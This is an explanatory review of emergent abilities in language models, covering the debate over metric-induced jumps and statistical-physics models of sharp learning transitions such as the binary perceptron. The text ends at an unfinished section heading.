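# Statistical physics accounts of emergent abilities and sharp capability transitions

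## Sudden abilities in language models and the physics terms used to describe them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. As developers give it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more data and more computing time, its predictions improve steadily on average, but particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller or less trained models lack it, larger or longer trained ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the earlier trend. Statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of large collections of parts from rules about the individual parts, has a well-developed theory of sudden change. Physicists have used it to build simplified models of learning, and in many of these one can derive a jump in performance with pen and paper.

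### The case of arithmetic

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They infer that such an ability cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their definition is the one researchers use most, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025). Wei and colleagues collected dozens of reported cases, including one in which models add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models (2020) scored close to zero on this arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score then rose sharply at the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2·10^22 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. Google's LaMDA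 models stayed near zero for longer, up to 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations.

The GPT-3 results come from OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Each model saw a few worked examples in its prompt and then answered 2,000 random problems, with credit only for exact answers. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, about 25% of four-digit ones and 9 to 10% of five-digit ones. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that three-digit accuracy was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion. Memorization cannot explain much of this accuracy. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, and many of the wrong answers came from forgetting to carry, a mistake one makes while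 actually adding.

This curve doesn't show whether accuracy rose suddenly, though, because OpenAI's family had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The steepest part of the plot is a line drawn between two points, and accuracy could have jumped somewhere in that gap or risen gradually across it. On a set of word-unscrambling tasks, the same models mostly improved smoothly with size.

Current models do three-digit sums easily, and they manage far longer ones when they can write out their working. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The model solved 217, and its three errors were all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Models do worse without working. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for just the answer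 and saw accuracy fall as the numbers grew to dozens of digits.

The threshold for addition has also moved since GPT-3. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, measured 100% accuracy on three-digit addition in Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is smaller than the GPT-3 version that scored 8%. Their problems were easier because they involved no carrying, but the gap is still very large. Wei and colleagues had expected such shifts. They list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM, at 62 billion parameters, beat chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, and they suggest better training data as one possible reason. The 13-billion-parameter threshold is therefore specific to GPT-3 and the way OpenAI trained it.

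### The smooth curve beside it

During training a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and the pretraining loss is the average of this over a large body of held-out text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that this average follows a power law in each of three quantities:

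- with the number of parameters N, the loss falls as N^(−0.076);
- with the number of training tokens D, as D^(−0.095);
- with the training compute C, spent on a model of the best size, as C^(−0.050).

Each law holds only while the other quantities are not the bottleneck. The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%, whatever the starting point. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, but they cannot continue forever because text is never perfectly predictable. Later versions of the law therefore add a constant floor that the loss approaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical fits whose slope can differ between regimes.

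The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took about thirteen times as much compute to train as the 13-billion-parameter version. The compute scaling law predicts that this increase lowers loss by roughly 12%, yet accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80%. How can such a gradual change in loss produce such a sudden gain in ability?

Ganguli and colleagues compare the problem to weather forecasting, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss stays smooth. For example, if one token in a million belongs to a three-digit sum, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0, the average loss falls by 0.000005, too little to see on a plot. This explains how a sudden change can coexist with a smooth average, but not why performance on the task changes abruptly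 rather than gradually. The choice of scoring rule may be part of the explanation, though how large a part is disputed. It is probably not the whole explanation, because *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp gains even in the probability that models give to the correct token, a measure with no pass/fail threshold.

### Sudden along which axis?

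Three different quantities can stand on the horizontal axis of such a plot, and people use the word "emergent" for all of them.

If the axis is training time, every point shows the same network at a later moment of one run. If it is the amount of data, every point is a separate network trained to the end on its own dataset, and the question is whether the examples are enough to determine the rule. If it is model size, the points are separate networks with different numbers of parameters. In practice, these quantities can vary together. Wei and colleagues plot against compute, which in most model families rises roughly in step with size. But they conclude that scale can't be reduced to a single number, pointing out that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher for similar compute.

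A jump in accuracy during training does not guarantee a jump across model sizes. Suppose every network learns addition abruptly at some training step, and larger networks reach that step sooner. If all the networks train for 100,000 steps, a plot of final accuracy against size jumps at the size that learns addition at step 100,000. Training for twice as long moves the jump to a smaller size, although neither addition nor the networks have changed. If the learning step also varies randomly between runs, averaging many runs at each size turns the jump into a slope, even though each run still learns addition abruptly.

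The effects of data and training time also need to be distinguished. A dataset may contain enough examples to determine a rule uniquely, but the training procedure may still need an impractically long time to find it. In grokking, a network that has already fitted its training examples starts to generalize only much later, with no new data. Ganguli and colleagues mention grokking as similar behaviour that occurs within one training run rather than across model sizes. A theory of sudden learning therefore has to specify which quantity is changing, such as model size, data or training time. Evidence for the theory has to come from varying the same quantity, or from an argument that links it to the one that was varied.

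### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Wei and colleagues call the jump in arithmetic a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. Much of the field uses the term just as loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, applies it to any qualitative shift, without assuming that behaviour and internal structure change together or discontinuously. The term has a narrower meaning in physics, which water can illustrate.

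When steam at ordinary atmospheric pressure is cooled slowly, it condenses into water at 100 °C. The temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that the experimenter varies. The order parameter is a number that is near zero before the new state forms and clearly non-zero afterwards. Here it can be the density in excess of the steam's, which jumps from zero to about 960 kilograms per cubic metre at that point. A transition with such a jump is called first-order. The jump happens because liquid replaces vapour as the more stable state. At 100 °C both can exist side by side, as they do in a boiling kettle.

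Repeating the experiment at higher pressure makes the steam denser, the hot water less dense, and the jump in density smaller. At about 218 atmospheres and 374 °C, the jump disappears. The transition at this point is continuous, or second-order, which means the order parameter moves away from zero without a jump, though its curve still has a kink. *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems* (2013) uses water for the same purpose and notes that its transitions are all first-order except at this one point. At still higher pressures, only one fluid phase exists. Cooling it can still raise the density steeply within a narrow range of temperature, but this change is called a crossover because the curve has neither a jump nor a kink.

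On a plot with few points, a crossover and a first-order transition can look the same. What separates them is their response to the size of the system, and here the physics has an awkward feature. As Leo Kadanoff put it in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009), phase transitions cannot strictly occur in any finite system. One can see why from a rough calculation. Let N be the number of molecules, and let g be the advantage of liquid over vapour per molecule, in units of thermal energy. Ignoring mixtures of the two, the odds of finding the system liquid are

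e^(N·g) to 1.

As the temperature drops past the boiling point, g passes smoothly through zero. With N = 100 and g = 0.01, the odds are only 2.7 to 1, so a cluster of a hundred molecules changes state gradually over a broad range of temperatures. With N = 10^25, or about 300 grams of water, the same g gives odds of e to the power 10^23. The change happens over a range of g about 1/N wide, so the curve is very steep when N is large, but it stays smooth unless N is infinite.

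The *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) use a freezing bucket of water to explain that the jump at freezing is a discontinuity for all practical purposes, and that physicists locate it by studying the limit of infinitely many molecules. This procedure finds no discontinuity in a crossover, because adding molecules does not make the curve steeper.

In physics, the control parameter varies while the system size stays large and fixed, but in the plots of Wei and colleagues, model size is the control parameter. A jump along that axis may be real and important, but calling it a phase transition in the strict sense requires another quantity that can be taken to infinity, and a demonstration that the jump sharpens as that quantity grows.

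### A teacher, a student and one number

Real networks are also difficult because nobody knows in advance what to measure. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (Pei, 2025) matches terms between the two fields and finds no neural network counterpart to the order parameter. Test accuracy is a poor substitute because it records only the behaviour and not the structure that produces it. Following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, Berti and colleagues would like to see a compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour before they call an ability emergent. They regard an abrupt benchmark curve as neither necessary nor sufficient.

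The teacher-student model gets around the difficulty by construction. The theorist fixes a rule, the teacher, for instance a network with a known list of weights w*. The teacher labels randomly drawn inputs, and a second network, the student, adjusts its own weights w to reproduce the labels. Since the right answer is known, one can measure directly how close the student has come. The usual measure is the overlap,

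m = (w · w*) / (|w| |w*|),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. A student with many randomly chosen weights starts very near m = 0, and at m = 1 it points exactly along the teacher. In the simplest case, where both networks answer yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum and the inputs have no preferred direction, the student errs on a fraction arccos(m)/π of new inputs. That is half of them at m = 0 and none at m = 1. One number thus replaces thousands of weights, and the theorist can ask whether it jumps, kinks or glides as the number of examples per weight increases. The infinite system is at hand as well: let the number of weights and the number of examples grow together at a fixed ratio.

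The price is realism. Language comes with no teacher whose weights one could compare, and its inputs are anything but random.

The student, like nearly all neural networks, learns by some form of stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm draws a small random batch of examples, computes which way to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, and moves the weights slightly in those directions. Because the batch is random, the movement is partly random too. Pei compares the loss to the energy of a physical system and this randomness to the random motion caused by heat. The comparison is useful but loose, because a heat bath has one temperature, while the noise from batches changes as the weights move. In the online version, every step uses fresh examples, so training time also measures the amount of data used.

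These terms can describe the known possible causes of a sudden ability, several of which may act in the same model.

- The scoring rule: a test that accepts only a perfect answer can turn steady progress into a jump.
- Competition between solutions, as between liquid and vapour: with enough data the exact rule overtakes a mediocre approximation.
- Slow escape from a plateau, a long stretch of training in which the loss barely falls because the student has hardly any signal to follow.
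- Feature learning, in which the network's internal features change to fit the task after a period when they hardly moved.
- Skills of unequal frequency: the network learns each one abruptly, the common ones first, and the sum over all of them looks smooth.
- Percolation, the joining of small clusters into one large connected cluster once there are enough links between them.
- Attention circuits such as induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the same text and which form within a short stretch of training.

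## How a scoring rule can turn steady progress into a jump

Many of the tests on which abilities appear suddenly give credit only for a perfect answer, as OpenAI's test of GPT-3's arithmetic did. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that such rules can create a jump by themselves. They attributed both the sharpness and the unpredictability of emergent abilities to how researchers score the tests. On their account, a model family gets steadily better at choosing each token, but its score stays near zero until errors are rare enough for whole answers to be correct.

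### Ten tokens, all of them right

Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Chance p of getting each token right | Whole answers right (p^10) | Wrong tokens per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
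| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Between p = 0.50 and p = 0.80 the model gets rid of more than half its errors, but the exact-match score rises by only 11 points. Between 0.80 and 0.99 it rises by 79 points. The last column scores the same answers by L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p grows. This approximates the token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer.

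Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real errors are not independent. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that the argument still holds. If q is the chance that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps were, then by the chain rule of probability, a task of r steps succeeds with probability q^r, however strongly the steps depend on one another. If q differs from step to step, the probability is the product of the different values, which compounds in the same way. The slope of the q^r curve is r·q^(r−1), so when q is close to 1, each percentage point gained in q adds about r points to the score.

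To get from p to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, say as (N/c)^(−a) with constants c and a. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, p = exp(−(N/c)^(−a)), and the accuracy on whole answers is

exp(−L·(N/c)^(−a)).

They offer this as an illustration and don't insist on the power law.

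### How much steepness the formula can supply

Plots of emergent abilities nearly always put model size or compute on a logarithmic axis. On such an axis, a longer answer shifts the curve described above towards larger models by a factor of L^(1/a), but does not make it steeper. Physicists would call this rise a crossover because its width stays the same as L grows.

The steepness depends only on a. Accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% when the loss falls by a factor of 22, which requires size to grow by a factor of 22^(1/a). Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for the average loss. With that value, the climb would be gradual, taking more than seventeen orders of magnitude. For the climb to take only two orders of magnitude, a has to be about 0.67, almost nine times as large.

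GPT-3's three-digit sums show the same discrepancy. If the formula holds exactly, the total loss on an answer was 2.5 for the 13-billion-parameter model, which got 8% right, and 0.22 for the 175-billion-parameter model, which got 80% right. This loss fell elevenfold, while the scaling law for compute predicts that the average loss falls by about 12% over the same range. If every answer has four digits, the maximum for such a sum, these scores imply that the chance of getting a digit right was below 32% for models under 6 billion parameters, 53% at 13 billion and 95% at 175 billion. Accuracy per digit therefore rose much more gradually than accuracy on whole answers, which went from under 1% to 8% to 80%, so the scoring rule explains a good part of the jump. But it cannot explain why the loss on these particular tokens fell so much faster than the loss on text in general.

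### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 family models they could query, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with size. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the plots, calls exact match a "hard" metric and edit distance a "soft" one.

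Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that the small models' true accuracy was above zero. A test with n questions cannot register a nonzero accuracy below 1/n. A model with p = 0.50 on ten-token answers gets about one in a thousand right, so it will score exactly zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten. When they generated more test questions, all four models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. Larger tests could therefore help forecast an ability, because they can show accuracy rising from 0.1% to 1% where a smaller test might record only zeros.

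Berti and colleagues are not persuaded that the jump has disappeared. They point out that the curves under edit distance are irregular at several answer lengths. The plot that shows small accuracies improving steadily uses a logarithmic vertical axis, so a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more space than a rise from 1% to 10%. Schaeffer and colleagues also claim only a qualitative match between data and formula, with no error bounds or statistical test. These objections are fair. With four models, and none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, smoothness is about as hard to establish as a jump. But the logarithmic axis is less misleading than Berti and colleagues suggest. It hides the size of the final rise, but it is the right axis for checking whether accuracy was already improving among the small models.

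A more serious objection is that the soft metric itself can misrepresent how wrong an answer is. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* that if the task is 10 + 11, token edit distance gives 22 and 11 the same score. Each has one digit different from the correct answer, 21, but 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Lubana and colleagues argue that it is easy to invent a continuous metric if one ignores the structure of the task, but that such a metric is unlikely to track progress in learning it.

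Edit distance is a reasonable stand-in for the error rate per token, which is all the derivation needs. But a model can lower its edit distance without learning to add. It can learn how many digits the answer should have, then guess the leading digit from the size of the two numbers. Each habit lowers the edit distance a little, but neither would reliably produce a correct four-digit sum. A smooth curve may therefore combine gains from several different abilities, with addition only the last to be learned.

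### Other benchmarks, and jumps made to order

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the pattern seen in arithmetic held across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, many of them scored in several ways. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly, the jump should be visible under every reasonable metric. They used an "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance across model sizes by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. By this score, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench ever showed a possible emergent ability. In a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, the number was 4, and two metrics, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise, so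 a tiny change in probability can flip a question from wrong to right.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, which the paper does not give. If a metric is used to score most of the tasks, most of the jumps will appear under it whether or not it causes them. Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer and colleagues count only emergence scores above 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump.

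BIG-Bench has tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some of them will appear to show jumps by chance, so anyone who searches for steep curves will find a few.

Berti and colleagues also cite tasks from the collection of Wei and colleagues on which even scores with partial credit jumped: modified arithmetic, naming chemical elements, transcribing speech sounds, and French–English translation. The translation case is weak evidence because the jump they describe was in BLEU, a score based on runs of up to four words that the model's translation shares with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is a sharp metric even though it gives partial credit. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no run of four words, and in simulations the score drops steeply as the error rate per token rises slightly.

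For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce apparent emergent abilities in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error lay below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed, for suitable cutoffs, to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also improved gradually, but their ability seemed to jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right. The same scoring rule produced an apparent jump in an older type of image network that classified handwritten digits.

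These experiments show that a metric can produce a convincing jump where the underlying error changes smoothly. They do not show how often this has happened in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some published emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that their paper does not rule out real ones.

### A threshold that survives softer scores

If the scoring rule alone caused these jumps, every jump should disappear under a continuous metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for a jump that remained. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved copies during training, and plotted each copy's performance on 12 datasets against its pretraining loss.

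On eight of the datasets, among them trivia and reading comprehension, the models improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four they did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and improved from there. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The three model sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained for long enough did as well as a larger one at the same loss. A threshold in loss also implies one in size. If all models see the same number of tokens and the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor and N₀ and α are constants, then the loss reaches a threshold η at the size

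N = N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α),

and every smaller model stays at chance.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss at which accuracy began to rise, and then rose too. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model assigns and the truth, is better when lower, and it fell even before that threshold. But the score can improve just because a model becomes less overconfident. On four-option questions, a model that ignores the question and always puts all its probability on option A has an average score of 1.5, while one that ignores the question and gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 is therefore evidence of knowledge, and the models that Du and colleagues tested fell below 0.75 at the threshold.

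In one of the original tests, Schaeffer and colleagues took BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA family jumped under multiple choice grade and showed that the jump disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues estimated what pure guessing would score on those tasks, for which they had to assume that the published scores were divided by the number of options. They found that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing. If they are right, the smooth part of the curve shows small models learning to spread their guesses, and the ability to answer appears only in the largest model.

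The result has limits. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on MMLU and C-Eval. They scored both versions of GSM8K by exact match on the final answer of a multi-step calculation, which is where the p^L effect should appear. The threshold of 2.2 is specific to their text and tokenizer and does not carry over to other models. The curves also look more like a continuous transition than a jump. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" below the threshold, although Berti and colleagues speak of performance jumps. The formula Du and colleagues propose is zero above the threshold and a smooth function below it, so it describes a continuous transition if the function starts from zero. We cannot tell from the data whether the curves have a real kink or only a tight bend.

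The need to learn the multiple-choice format does not explain why the models improved later on MMLU, because they improved from the beginning on RACE, a reading test with a very similar format. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is harder.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

If every rescored curve were perfectly smooth, the models' answers could be explained without a jump. It would still be unclear whether something had changed abruptly inside the network.

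A model that adds each column of digits correctly but never carries gets about 64% of the last four digits right when adding random four-digit numbers, and gets all four right (an exact match) in about 17% of sums. If it then learns to carry all at once, both scores rise to 100%. The change looks dramatic under exact match, but under the digit score it looks like one more step in a steady climb, particularly on a plot with four model sizes. Neither score is enough to tell whether a model has suddenly acquired a new procedure, as this one has, because both summarize only its output.

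Averaging scores across questions can smooth over real jumps and also create apparent ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that performance on easy questions may level off or decline while performance on hard ones improves, so that the total stagnates and then seems to take off. A continuous score can also improve without the model getting better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Earlier work had found that the correct options in BIG-Bench became steadily more probable as models trained. Du and colleagues reply that the wrong options became more probable too, and that the two separated only towards the end of training, so for most of that time the models were learning what an answer looks like.

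The metric account makes a testable prediction. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) describes a test that scores the same models with both the original metric and a continuous one, then fits a curve to the continuous scores using only the models below the jump. The test uses this curve to predict the model size at which the original score should start rising sharply, and compares that with the size at which it did. A discontinuity in the continuous score itself would count against the account.

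Something similar has appeared during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports sharp gains in correct-token probability on tasks with a one-token answer, where L is 1 and there is nothing to compound. Each gain occurred between consecutive saved copies of the model, usually 1,000 training steps apart, and its timing varied with the random starting weights. The network's attention patterns changed in the same interval. This is good evidence of a real change within a run, though it does not show that any particular jump across model sizes has the same cause. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported cases and not others, and says it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect changes in mechanism.

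### When only the whole answer counts

Jason Wei, who led the paper that defined emergent abilities, has a blunter reply, reported by Quanta Magazine: the right answer is all that matters in a task like arithmetic. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, even if its total is close to the correct sum. The same goes for a password, a proof, or a program that has to run. In such cases exact match measures what people want, so it is not a distortion, and p is the artificial quantity.

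The effect is stronger for long tasks. If a job takes 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its jobs. At 99.9% it finishes 90%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step thus turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works, whether the task is useful or harmful. Real systems can often notice and repair their mistakes, so the relevant error rate counts only the mistakes that go uncorrected. That rate may fall even if single steps become no more accurate.

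In many other tasks, an imperfect answer is still useful, such as a translation with one clumsy phrase. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the best metric may depend on what people value, and they knew of no study that had measured whether human judgment has thresholds.

A jump in the strict score can have real consequences and still be predictable. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives as the first reason to care about emergence that it can't easily be extrapolated from smaller models. The formula p^L suggests that sometimes it can. If three successive models get each token right with probability 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the error rate is halving each time, so the next model should reach 0.975 and get 78% of ten-token answers right. This forecast holds as long as p measures the ability in question and keeps improving at the same pace.

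## The binary perceptron, a model that jumps to perfect generalization

A strict scoring rule can explain a sudden jump in ability only if some underlying quantity improves smoothly. That explanation fails for the binary perceptron, a small model of learning that physicists solved around 1990. Its error on single yes-or-no questions falls gradually as the training set grows, then drops from about a quarter to zero at a particular training set size.

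### Two networks with weights of plus or minus one

A perceptron is a neural network with a single layer. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no otherwise. In the binary version, every weight is either +1 or −1. A teacher perceptron, whose weights are set by N coin flips, labels P random inputs, and a student perceptron, also binary, must reproduce the labels. The control parameter is α = P/N, the number of examples per weight. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Complex Systems and Physical Models*, let N and P go to infinity together while α stays fixed.

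The order parameter is again the overlap between student and teacher, now written R. With binary weights, R is the fraction of weights on which the two agree minus the fraction on which they differ, so a student that matches 85% of the teacher's weights has R = 0.7. The student's error is arccos(R)/π, as before, because each network divides the inputs with a flat boundary and the two disagree only on inputs between the boundaries.

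Each answer is a single yes or no, so errors cannot compound over a long answer. If R jumps from 0.7 to 1, the error drops from 25% to 0. Any other metric that distinguishes a student with R = 0.7 from one with R = 1 also jumps.

The jump to perfect generalization cannot happen before α = 1. Each label carries at most one bit of information and the teacher's weights contain N bits, so fewer than N examples cannot determine them.

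### Counting the wrong students

There are 2^N possible students, and each training example rules out those that get it wrong. The teacher's own weights are never ruled out. Once they are the only ones left, any student that fits the examples generalizes perfectly.

It helps to group the students by their overlap with the teacher. The number of students at overlap R is the number of ways to pick which N(1−R)/2 weights are wrong. For large N this grows as exp(N·s(R)). Here s is the binary entropy of p = (1+R)/2, the share of weights that the student has right:

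s(R) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p).

A student with error ε = arccos(R)/π passes one random example with probability 1 − ε, and all αN of them with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). The average number of survivors at overlap R is therefore

exp(N·[s(R) + α·ln(1 − ε)]).

If the bracket is positive, this number is astronomically large, and if it is negative, practically nobody survives. The sign changes at

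α(R) = s(R) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

| Overlap R | Weights right | Error ε | s(R) | α(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33% | 0.562 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 25% | 0.423 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 14% | 0.199 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 4.5% | 0.031 | 0.68 |

Students at R = 0 are the most numerous by far, but each has only an even chance of passing an example, so α = 1 is enough to eliminate them. Near-copies of the teacher pass most examples, but they are so few that an even smaller α eliminates them. The students hardest to eliminate lie in between, near R = 0.7, where the last column peaks at about 1.448. Above that value of α, no wrong student is left.

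The jump in the overlap R follows from the same numbers. At α = 1, most of the perceptrons that still fit every example have R of about 0.5, and for N = 1,000 there are about e^157 of them. As α grows towards 1.448, R for most of the remaining perceptrons rises to about 0.7. By then the examples have long since eliminated all those at 0.99. When the perceptrons at 0.7 are eliminated too, none remain between them and the teacher, so the overlap jumps to 1. This is a first-order transition, like the condensation of steam, because one solution is replaced by another that is still far from it.

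The jump also gets sharper as the network grows. If α exceeds the threshold by 0.01, the average number of survivors near R = 0.7 is roughly e^(−0.0029N), which is about 0.75 for a network of 100 weights and about 10^(−13) for one of 10,000.

Mathematicians soon confirmed this transition. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) proved that at α = 2.0821 the chance that any wrong student still fits all the examples is vanishingly small. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin, 1992) proved that the average number of such students switches from exponentially large to vanishingly small at α = 1.44797, the value the counting argument gives.

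### Why the average overstates the threshold

The true threshold is lower, because this count is an average over all possible training sets, and a few rare sets can dominate it. Suppose one training set in a million leaves a billion wrong students and the others leave none. The average is then a thousand, although almost every training set is enough to identify the teacher. In the perceptron, the rare sets become exponentially rarer as N grows, but the number of wrong students they leave also grows exponentially, so the distortion persists however large the network is.

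The value 1.448 is an upper bound on the threshold, because a typical training set leaves no wrong survivors when their average number vanishes. To get the typical number of wrong survivors, Lucibello and Malatesta average its logarithm, which a few huge values affect much less. That calculation requires the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, and gives a threshold of about 1.245. Between 1.245 and 1.448, only the teacher fits a typical training set, even though the average number of wrong survivors is still enormous.

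Géza Györgyi described this first-order transition in 1990. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) showed by calculation and simulation that discrete weights can produce a discontinuous transition to perfect generalization. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) worked out the theory at length, with the kind of averaging used above as one of two approximations.

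The replica method is not rigorous, so the exact threshold remained a conjecture for 27 years. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the formula behind it for a broad class of models. They place the jump at 1.249. They evaluated the formula numerically without bounding the error, so the small difference from the conjectured value is probably numerical error.

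All of this is consistent with the standard worst-case theory of learning, whose bounds on the error shrink smoothly as data accumulate. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) points out that the error itself need not be smooth just because its upper bound is.

### What changes when the weights are continuous

Now let the weights take any real values, with only the overall length of the weight vector fixed. The same argument works with volumes in place of numbers. The volume of students at an angle θ from the teacher goes roughly as (sin θ)^N, and a fraction (1 − θ/π)^(αN) of it survives. The product is largest where

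cot θ = α/(π − θ).

As θ increases, the left side falls and the right side rises, so for each α they meet at exactly one angle, and there is no second solution to switch to. For large α this angle is about π/α, which makes the error about 1/α. The error is 9% at α = 10 and 1% at α = 100, and it never reaches zero.

In a more careful treatment, Sompolinsky and colleagues derived the same 1/α law for any training error that varies smoothly with continuous weights. Barbier and colleagues computed the best achievable error for a perceptron in which some weights are zero and the rest follow a bell curve, and also found a smooth decline.

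A student with continuous weights can differ from the teacher by too little for the training examples to reveal, but a binary student that differs at all has at least one weight wrong. Even one wrong weight is easy to detect, because it causes errors on about 2/(π√N) of all inputs. For N = 10,000 that is 0.6%, so a training set of 15,000 examples contains about 95 inputs that reveal the mistake. The chance that it contains none is below 10^(−41).

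A student's error grows as the square root of its number of wrong weights. Close to the teacher, this growth outweighs the increase in the number of students to eliminate, so the near-copies vanish first. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, used the same square-root effect to prove that fitting students are isolated even when the labels are random rather than set by a teacher. At every α for which fitting students exist, almost every one differs from all the others in at least a fixed fraction of its weights.

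A jump can also occur with continuous weights. Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, studied networks in which many hidden units vote on the answer. When the number of examples was proportional to the number of weights, the error dropped discontinuously for both binary and continuous weights.

### Enough data to fix the rule, too little to find it

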